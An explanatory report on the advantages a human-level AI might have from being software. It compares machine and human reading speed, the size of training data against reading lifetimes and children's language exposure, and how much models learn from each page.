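# What a human-level AI could do that people cannot: reading, memory, languages and moving between computers

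## The claim and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. People who write about AGI often claim that even if such a system were no smarter than a person, it would have abilities that no person has, because it would be software. It could read more than anyone reads in a lifetime, store what it learned and pass it on, work in many more languages, move between computers, and run in as many copies as the hardware allowed.

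In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues against building AGI at all. A short popular version asks readers to imagine a system that speaks 50 languages, is an expert in every academic subject, reads a whole book in seconds and works ten times faster than they do. Aguirre then says that existing AI tools can already do much of this. A footnote in the full essay gives more general reasons to expect software to have an advantage: it does not tire, runs faster on more computing power, keeps its expertise when copied, and communicates at machine speed.

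Aguirre's picture mixes being very capable with being software. Expertise in every subject is a high level of ability, whatever the system runs on. Perfect copying has nothing to do with ability, since a spreadsheet can also be copied perfectly. The claim worth testing is about what a mind would gain from being software if its ability stayed at an ordinary human level, so it is important to define that level.

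### What "human-level" means

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already beat people at many things. They use "superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

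Aguirre sets the bar for "full" AGI much higher, at or above top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and acknowledges that no human has this sort of intelligence. That definition makes the claim nearly trivial, because such a system would surpass any single person even without its reading speed or its copies. The claim is more informative under the median definition, so this report uses "AGI" in that sense from here on.

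The phrase "no cleverer than a person" is still awkward. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of intelligence on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. If intelligence is performance across tasks, then faster reading and a bigger memory raise it, and a mind of average intelligence that has read a whole library is close to a contradiction. The best solution is probably to define ordinary intelligence by performance on tasks where reading speed and memory hardly matter, such as a short problem with no time limit, and then ask what the other abilities add. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) makes a related distinction between intelligence and "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends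 on its allies and resources. A thousand copies of a mediocre mind have more optimization power than one copy, even though each is only as intelligent as the original.

Generality, or breadth, varies independently of a system's level of intelligence, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google pointed out to George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely write a paragraph, but people could ask them for nearly anything.

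Other people use these words differently. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 article, and a group of researchers including Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again around 2002. Huxiu counts four incompatible definitions now in use, based on economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of cognitive abilities, and the acceleration of research. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman spoke of the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that people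 who call AI human-level usually have in mind well-specified tasks done under supervision, while people who deny it are thinking of a system that could be trusted to work unsupervised.

The official US definition of "superintelligence" is too broad to use here. The executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order gives the new term the old term's legal definition, which could cover a spam filter.

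### How a language model learns and runs

The systems closest to AGI today are built around language models, and most of the abilities discussed here come directly from how those models work.

A language model processes text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A small program first cuts the text into these tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks, and gives each one a number. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The same text can take more tokens in other languages. In an example from a University of New Mexico teaching page, the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" is 13 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its French translation is 19, partly because *voudrais* is split into three pieces. With the newer GPT-5, the French is 15 tokens.

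The model is a set of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights (or parameters), whose values are set by training. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times, over a large fraction of all the good text ever written. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides further changes to the weights. Aguirre estimated that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without stopping, that many operations would take something like a billion years.

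Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, computes probabilities for the next one, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. It produces all its text this way, including any reasoning that the user never sees. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time.

A running model can therefore draw on knowledge in two places, its weights and its working state. The weights hold what the model retained from training. The working state holds the text in the context window, the intermediate results computed from that text, and any notes or files the system keeps. When the working state is deleted, the model loses whatever it learned during the job unless somebody saved it. Preserving this state can greatly improve performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive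 puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, and the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning state between requests, according to figures that the AGI Society collected.

An instance is one running process of a model. Many instances can run from the same weights at the same time, which is how a company serves millions of users with one model. Every instance starts with everything the model learned in training. An instance has no access to another's context window unless software passes the contents along, but this is easy to do, and developers routinely have one instance check another's work.

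### Three lists of advantages

The claim that software minds would have special advantages is older than these systems. In 2012, Sotala wrote about digital minds in general, including "uploads" (hypothetical copies of human brains running as programs), and sorted their possible advantages into four categories.

The first category is hardware. A digital mind can move to a more powerful machine, and even a 10% gain in speed amounts to more than an extra month every year. Self-improvement covers a mind that rewrites its own algorithms or motives, or designs new mental modules for itself. Sotala's co-operation category covers copying, perfect teamwork between copies, better communication and the transfer of skills. The last category, human handicaps, lists things a digital mind might lack, such as biased reasoning and beliefs held for social reasons.

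Sotala describes what these advantages depend on. More processors do not always mean more speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With *f* at 90%, a thousand processors finish the job only about ten times faster than one, because the remaining tenth has to run in sequence. Copying needs enough hardware to run the copies. Nearly everything else on the list needs minds that are easy to understand and modify, and language models have turned out to be hard to understand. Their developers can change the weights at will, but Aguirre describes those weights as inscrutable numbers that nobody can read as thoughts. Copying a model does not require understanding it, so the case for copying is stronger than the case for self-redesign.

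The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten sources of advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. The five hardware advantages are the speed of the components, the speed of signals between them, the number of components, storage capacity, and a mixed group of reliability, lifespan and sensors. The five software advantages are ease of editing, ease of duplication, shared goals among copies, shared memory, and new modules and algorithms. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Bostrom also explains that the brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many of them at once, so this difference does not mean that a computer would think ten million times faster. He adds that minds can swap memories as data files only if they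 store them in a common format, which copies of one program would have but two unrelated systems might not.

Genewein and colleagues start from the fact that people have the complete program of an AI system but not of a brain. Any sufficiently powerful computer can therefore run the system, and its operators can pause it, speed it up, or copy it together with its memories. Their table has six rows: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorization, substrate independence (running on different computers), lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of learning experiences. The table leaves out self-improvement and freedom from bias, which makes sense because they wanted properties that grow with computing power, and they treat self-improvement separately as a route to superintelligence.

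The abilities at issue here line up with the three lists roughly as follows.

| Ability | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a great deal, fast | Processing power; superior communication | Component speed; sensors | Input/output speed; internal processing speed |
| Storing what it learned | Increased memory | Storage capacity | Working memory capacity and memorization |
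| Sharing what it learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experiences |
| Using many languages | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Making copies | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Moving to another computer | Only as a hardware upgrade | No separate entry | Substrate independence |

Languages have no row anywhere, though they come first in Aguirre's picture, probably because they follow from reading and memory. A system that has read a great deal of Polish, Tamil and Swahili, and remembers it, can use all three without a separate faculty for languages. This ability should therefore be weaker where there is little text to read, unlike copying or relocation. Moving between computers got its own row only in 2026. Sotala mentions it as a way to get better hardware, and Bostrom more or less takes it for granted.

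The agreement between the lists should count for less than it might seem, because the writers belong to one tradition and read each other. Sotala's idea of skill modules that a whole population shares, for example, comes partly from an earlier paper by Bostrom. None of the lists reports an experiment either. But Genewein and colleagues, who wrote the newest list, can point to working systems, which the earlier writers could not. They observe that current models take in several books in seconds and have memorized large parts of the internet.

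They also mention some disadvantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, since analog computation can use less energy than digital. And the computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that slow input and output helped humans, because people can take in and pass on so little information that they had to form deep models of the world and compact abstractions. A machine that can take in and pass on much more might never need to. If he is right, the advantage in the first row of the table is partly a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give models human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

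### Compared with whom?

The size of a human-level AI's advantage depends a great deal on whether we compare the AI with a person with no aids, a person with tools, or an organisation.

Suppose someone needs the date of the Treaty of Kiel, under which Denmark gave up Norway. Most people never knew it and can't work it out by thinking. A language model that has the date in its weights produces the answer, 14 January 1814, in about a second. A person with a search engine would be perhaps half a minute slower. A foreign ministry with an archive would do as well as the model or better. A model may state a wrong date as confidently as the right one. Someone at the ministry can open the treaty register, confirm the date against the document, and say whether the questioner wants the day of signing or the day of ratification.

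That example favors the humans because it involves finding only one fact. Dating every treaty that ever moved a European border, from sources in a dozen languages, would take the person with a search engine months. The ministry could also do it, by assigning a team. The model's remaining advantage over the ministry is in time and money, which may still be large, but it doesn't mean the model can do something the ministry cannot.

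The middle comparison needs a rule about which tools to allow. Genewein and colleagues point out that technology keeps raising what humans can do, and that in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. They fix the date at 2010 to rule this out. For a comparison with AGI, it seems fair to allow people search engines, archives, translation software and other aids short of AGI itself. This already weakens Aguirre's picture considerably, since a person with translation software can now get the gist of a text in any of 50 languages.

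The comparison with organisations is the most demanding. Sotala reports Bach's argument, from a 2010 paper, that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would extend the abilities they already have without making a qualitative difference. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but cannot make any of them think faster, that it becomes less efficient as it grows, and that small groups inside it can take control of it for their own ends. This reply is mostly about speed and coordination. Bach's argument still largely holds for reading, storage and languages, because a large library with a large staff can read and store a great deal and work in many languages.

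### In principle and now

The table in *From AGI to ASI* mixes claims about what current systems do with claims about what software could do. Its row on input speed describes today's models, while its row on substrate independence describes systems that could move between computers, "potentially even at runtime". The row on sharing includes pooling the raw learning signal among identical instances, a possibility that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has also stressed. This is different from an assistant learning something from one user and every copy knowing it the next day.

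The gap between the two is most obvious in lasting learning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* recounts an April 2026 interview in which Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind's research and expects AGI within two or three years, named lasting learning among the unsolved problems. Models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge when they meet something new, and they can lose track of details over a long task even when the context window is large. Their ability to work without tiring is also limited in practice. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. In unfamiliar environments, the same model invented its own shorthand notation and used it more efficiently than the median human, but it discarded the notation at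 the end of each task and had nothing to carry into the next.

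## How fast and how much a machine can read

The claim that an AI could read more than anyone reads in a lifetime does not distinguish intake, the amount of data that passes through a system, from learning, the lasting change that the data makes. A photocopier, for example, takes in a huge amount of text but learns nothing from it.

A language model can also read faster but have lower sample efficiency, meaning that it learns less from each page. *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (Nous Research, 2026) compares two models of the same design, each with 10 billion parameters. One read ordinary text throughout its training. For the early part of its training, the other took in several neighbouring tokens at a time as a single lump and predicted the next lump. When the two models were equally good at predicting text, the first had read 1.05 trillion tokens and the second had read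 2 trillion. The second model reached that level sooner, which was the purpose of the method, but it needed almost twice as much text.

A language model reads in two ways. In training, the text changes the model's weights, while at inference it only fills the context window. Suppose a lawyer gives a model a 300-page contract and asks about clause 41. The model has the exact wording available while it works, but loses it when the session ends unless somebody saves it. If the contract had been in the training data, it would have slightly changed the weights used by every later instance, but probably by too little for any of them to quote clause 41.

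### How fast people read

For much of the 20th century, psychologists put the normal speed of silent reading at about 300 words a minute. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English more slowly than that, at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Some of the older estimates came from short, very easy texts. In one widely used test, university students read 30-word paragraphs at a primary-school level for less than two minutes.

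The eyes partly limit reading speed. They stop about four times a second and take in seven or eight letters each time, which allows about 280 words a minute. But people also can't follow speech much faster than this, so the limit may lie in understanding language as much as in seeing it. A 2016 review that Brysbaert cites concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute, as speed-reading courses promise, without a severe loss of understanding. Education Progress puts the ceiling at 800 words a minute under laboratory conditions, with the print at the best size.

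If a token is three-quarters of a word, reading 238 words a minute is the same as reading about 5.3 tokens a second. An exceptional reader might read three times as fast.

### The estimate of 10 bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister argue that human behavior, including reading, runs at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task.

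An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. This figure excludes variation in how hard the typist strikes each key. The rate is similar for perception alone, which suggests that finger speed is not the bottleneck. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needed 5.5 seconds to inspect the cube. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so the champion took in about 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A record-holder who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits a second.

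The senses take in information far faster than people use it. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones of one eye about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister's paradox is that people use only about one bit in every hundred million they sense. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would collect less than 4 gigabytes (Cook, 2026, *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*).

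Critics have raised several objections to the estimate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip (Zimmer, 2024). Sauerbrei later co-wrote a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

Meister told Neith, in an interview for *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that fast unconscious processing is possible in principle but that nobody has shown a case of someone learning or responding that way. Zheng and Meister also argue that unconscious learning can involve very little information. When experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, the kittens' brains partly rewired to match. Even if the brains had adapted perfectly, narrowing the range of expected angles from 180 degrees to 40, they would have learned only about two bits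 of information.

Another criticism is that the rate isn't fixed. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had people follow a moving target and counted only the surprising part of its movement as information the brain had to process. The rate rose as the task got harder. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the behavioral measurements but points out that they all come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. How fast such a stream might run is still unknown.

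The figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude for deliberate tasks. Sauerbrei himself accepts it for those, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who took no part in the study but appears in its acknowledgments, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. Reading is relatively fast. Zheng and Meister's table lists it at 28 to 45 bits a second, and Brysbaert's average comes to about 20 at one bit per character. The dispute over the figure hardly matters for comparisons with machines, because researchers have measured reading directly in words, and even a tenfold correction would be small next to the gap between people and machines described below.

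### One training run, taken apart

The company Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters. According to its paper *Trinity Large*, the main training run covered 17 trillion tokens in 33 days. The model therefore read about 6 million tokens a second, which is about 1.1 million times as fast as the average adult reads.

Most of this factor comes from parallel processing. The run used 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). That works out to about 2,900 tokens a second per chip, or roughly 550 times human speed.

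The 550 is also a combined speed for several texts. The training program cut the text into passages of 8,192 tokens. At each step the system processed 12,288 passages (later 16,384), compared the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusted the weights once. The run had about 139,000 steps of about 20 seconds each, and each chip handled six to eight passages per step. A person would need about 26 minutes to read one passage. If a chip worked on all its passages side by side, it spent 20 seconds on each, which is about 75 times faster. The factor of 1.1 million is therefore roughly 2,048 chips, times seven passages per chip, times 75.

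The remaining 75 also depends on parallel work. In training, the model has the whole passage from the start, so it can predict the 8,000th token at the same time as the eighth, whereas a person reads one word after another.

The weights stay the same within a step, so nothing the model learns from one passage can help it with the other 16,000. It is as if thousands of people read separate pages for 20 seconds and then pooled their notes. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding more text to each step brings little extra progress, so more chips would not shorten such a run indefinitely. Sirovatka and colleagues chose a training method partly because it raises that point.

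An organisation of about 1.1 million people reading around the clock, or 3.4 million reading eight hours a day, could also get through 17 trillion tokens in the same 33 days. But each person would have read only a tiny part of the text, whereas training puts the results into one set of weights that any instance can use.

### Training sets in reading lifetimes

Someone who read for eight hours every day for 70 years would get through about 3.9 billion tokens. Hardly anyone reads that much, so the comparisons below overstate how much people read.

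| Model | Tokens read in training | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 0.4 trillion | about 100 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.9 trillion | 1,300 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 3,900 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 9,200 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 4,400 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 33.5 trillion | 8,600 |

The figures up to 2025 come from a table kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Lockwood describes the training of MAI-Base-1, a Microsoft model, as 30 trillion tokens of broad text, followed by 3.4 trillion and then 0.15 trillion with more science, mathematics and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, released in April 2026, on a similar amount, 33 trillion tokens, or some 8,500 lifetimes.

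Epoch AI's table has one much larger entry, 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. This number looks like an estimate from computing power, because OpenAI published the chip time for the run (2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips) but not a token count. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token, and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion per token. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the model read about 100 trillion or 200 trillion tokens, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. So a run of more than 100 trillion tokens has probably already happened, but its exact size is uncertain. Some of those tokens may be repeats, since a developer can feed in the same documents several times.

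Token counts can overstate how much distinct information a model has read. Of the 20 trillion tokens that Arcee AI's data supplier prepared for Trinity Large, more than 8 trillion were synthetic. Software had picked out good documents and rewritten them, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers. A model that reads five versions of an encyclopedia article reads five times as much text but sees the same facts each time, though the rewriting may still help it learn them.

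### Reading on the job

At inference, a model reads much faster than it writes. All the tokens in an existing document are available from the start, so the chips can process many of them together. The model has to generate new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The Trinity Large training run gives a rough estimate of reading speed. Only about a third of the arithmetic in training goes into reading the text, and the rest goes into working out how to change the weights. A chip that trained on 2,900 tokens a second could therefore read about 8,700 a second if it did nothing else and ran just as efficiently. At that speed, one chip would read a 90,000-word book (about 120,000 tokens) in 14 seconds, and eight chips would read it in about two. The average adult needs more than six hours. These estimates are consistent with Genewein and colleagues' remark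 that current models take in several books in seconds, although a larger model would need more chips to read as fast.

Machine reading would also be cheap. Arcee AI spent $20 million developing Trinity Large, including salaries, data and three smaller models. Even if all of that went on Trinity Large, training cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. Reading takes about a third as much computation, so it should cost under 40 cents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token against Trinity's 13 billion, which raises the cost to about $1.50 if cost grows in proportion to parameters. A person would need 53 hours to read a million tokens, which at $20 an hour would cost over $1,000. Customers pay a markup on the computing cost, and long inputs cost more than these estimates imply.

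A model relates each token to the ones before it, so as a text gets longer, each new token takes more computation and the cache of earlier tokens fills more of the chip's memory. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how DeepSeek made a window of a million tokens practical. Some layers compress every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries, while others compress every 128 tokens into one entry and use them all. With a million tokens in the window, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek's previous model did, and 10% of the cache memory. A model that has read a whole document may still have trouble retrieving some of its details. V4-Pro is noticeably less accurate at finding details in a million tokens than in a quarter of that.

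Models write much more slowly than they read. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, accepts up to a million tokens and writes 52.8 tokens a second. That is about ten times as fast as a person reads. Its longest possible output, 128,000 tokens, would take 40 minutes at that speed. Hidden reasoning is also writing, so a model that thinks at length about a document will spend most of its time thinking. Its speed advantage over a person on such a job may then be closer to ten or a hundred times than to the thousands of times that reading speed alone suggests.

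A person can quickly find a single fact in a long report by searching for it. Fast reading helps most when the relevant passages could be anywhere and nobody knows what words to search for, as when an auditor looks for a pattern of small irregularities across ten years of correspondence.

### What there is to read

A machine that reads fast eventually runs short of text. Epoch AI found that the training sets of language models had been growing by a factor of 3.7 a year. The biggest sets contained tens of trillions of words, and the biggest public collections were about ten times larger. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. At that growth rate, the biggest training sets would match the biggest public collections in about 21 months, or sooner if the collections are filtered, because much of the web is duplicates, menus and spam.

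Published training sets have not kept up that pace. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released a year later, on 33 trillion. At the earlier pace, the figure would have passed 130 trillion by then. Good text may be running out, developers may now prefer to spend their computing power on reinforcement learning, or those with the biggest training sets may not publish the size. Good text is certainly scarce enough that companies pay for trillions of tokens of rewritten text. But anyone can now get a large set that is already curated. *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) reports that the startup Essential AI released one of 24 trillion tokens.

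Much writing isn't public. Emails, medical records, company files and unscanned archives may well contain more useful detail than another crawl of the web. Permission matters more than reading speed for this material. No amount of web text can replace a hospital's records, for example, and a model can read them only if the hospital allows it.

People leave much of what they know unwritten. Jiang points out that a few words can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, so the words alone leave most of it out. Physical skills are even harder to write down. Someone learning to ride a bicycle has to get on one and practice, feeling each wobble and correcting it. Reading every cycling manual, which a machine could do in a minute, would not provide that practice.

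Text also carries little data compared with the senses. Trinity Large's training text averaged about 4.8 bytes per token if it was all English, so 2,048 chips processing 6 million tokens a second take in about 230 million bits a second. The cones of a single human eye can transmit seven times as much. A person looking out of the window may therefore take in more raw data than the chips, but keeps almost none of it.

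A machine can have as many cameras as its owner will pay for, and it can run through old recordings at high speed, but it can't speed up the events themselves. A thousand cameras on a thousand seedlings collect a thousand times as much data as one camera on one seedling, but they still need a month to record a month of growth. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, an AI that could read all the results in a second would still have to wait five years for them.

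## How much a machine learns from what it reads

A student who has to read a textbook ten times to pass an exam doesn't know more than a classmate who passed after reading it once. Language models may likewise need thousands of lifetimes of reading because they learn so little from each page, which would make all that reading much less of an advantage.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, defines sample efficiency by how much data a learner needs from a field before it can work there fluently and competently. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and credits most of the progress in AI models to more and better data.

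### Words heard and words read

Children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on the home, according to Frank (2023) in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. By the age of five, that adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week may have reached 400 million. Direct recordings give similar numbers. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded eight infants at home for up to 990 days each, and the transcripts came to between 6 million and 27 million words per child.

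Frank compared these figures with the models of the time, such as GPT-3, and found that the models were trained on roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times as many words. The gap has widened since then. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words.

| Person | Words heard or read | Words V4-Pro read for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 4 million |
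| Five-year-old who hears a lot of talk | 60 million | 400,000 |
| Twelve-year-old | up to about 100 million | 250,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 60,000 |

A fairer comparison would hold ability constant, because the model has also learned organic chemistry and Portuguese. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) follows a small model, Pythia-160m, through its training. After 300 billion tokens, it picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those 300 billion tokens are still over 2,000 times as much language as a child has heard by 13.

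Part of the reason may be that children get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, treats each word as a bucket that gains a drop each time the child hears it. The child starts to say the word when the bucket is full. Frank let the drops grow as the child got older, and fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word rise as a power of the child's age. If the drops stayed the same size, the power would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The fitted powers were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by at least 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

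Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ was about 1, so they showed no such acceleration. The evidence comes from fitting curves rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show whether the children improved because their brains matured or because they used the words they knew to work out new ones.

### What the eyes add

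Children look as well as listen, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks this reverses the comparison. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes and says a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone.

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces the arithmetic of an earlier version of this estimate. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, and if each carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times the training text of the largest models at that time. The newer figure of 10^14 assumes one byte a second per fibre, so the result depends on a rate that is uncertain by a factor of ten. Training sets have also grown, and V4-Pro's text comes to about 1.6 × 10^14 bytes at 4.8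 bytes a token. On the newer figure, the child and the model have received roughly the same amount of data, and the child's apparent efficiency disappears.

But the number of bytes a child receives doesn't measure the information in them. At one byte per fibre per second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing after the first moment. LeCun replies, in Le's summary, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. Such a system learns by predicting some parts of its input from others, which works only if the parts are related. This is a good reason to train machines on video, but it doesn't make every byte equally informative. If Zheng and Meister are right that people use about 10 bits a second, a four-year-old has used about 70 megabytes, less than a millionth of what came in. The knowledge a child ends up with can also take up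 little space. The Swaddle's *Kids’ Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* reports an estimate by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and colleagues that mastering a native language by 18 takes about 1.5 megabytes.

Blind people are a more direct test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised their case in the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. He roughly estimates that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. A four-year-old blind from birth would then have received about as much data as a sighted baby gets in two weeks. Yet people blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that depend on a missing sense. LeCun's answer, according to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that blind children have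 touch. Touch may well teach them a great deal, but if Byrnes's estimate is even roughly right, it supplies only a tiny fraction of the bytes that vision does. So the number of bytes can't be what makes children efficient, though handling things and talking with people might be.

Giving machines a child's view hasn't closed the gap so far. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* describes EgoBabyVLM, a challenge based on about a thousand hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by babies and toddlers. Models that combine vision and language did poorly on this messy footage. In 2024, a simple model learned to recognize objects such as a ball from one baby's camera footage, but that is far less than a two-year-old understands.

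### What the learner already knows

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats most such comparisons as unfair, because the teenager already has nearly two decades of experience in seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, and the network has none.

A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much prior experience helps people play a new game. People finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised the graphics so that players could no longer tell objects apart by how they looked, finishing took over 20 minutes, and many players resorted to memorizing moves. A learning program that played a related game mostly did as well without these visual cues as with them, because it had never relied on them.

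Byrnes accepts that the driving comparison is lopsided but doesn't think experience explains everything. He points out that no existing general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than their current methods. The essay's author replied that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system might learn to drive from about two years of varied driving, and gave this a 60% chance.

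Brains also have far more connections than models have parameters, so a bigger model might need less data. Patel has an argument against this, which another commenter quotes. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error, from DeepMind's work on its 2022 model Chinchilla, is

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. When developers balance size and data to get the most from their computing power, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first of these two, so the other could double without making the total worse. With β at about 0.28, that means getting by on roughly a tenth of the data. Size alone therefore can't close a gap of thousands or more, as long as the formula holds. It describes models of the current kind, and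 a different way of learning could follow a different curve.

### Training models on a child's budget

BabyLM, a competition that researchers have run every year since 2023, tests how well a model can do with about as much language as a child gets. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which the organizers rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A smaller track allows 10 million. The standard corpus includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. Competitors can go through their data at most ten times. A track added in 2026 covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

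The models learn grammar surprisingly well. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of that year's entries were comparable on grammar to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. New training objectives and model designs helped most. Many teams tried ordering the texts, for example from easy to hard, but this helped less.

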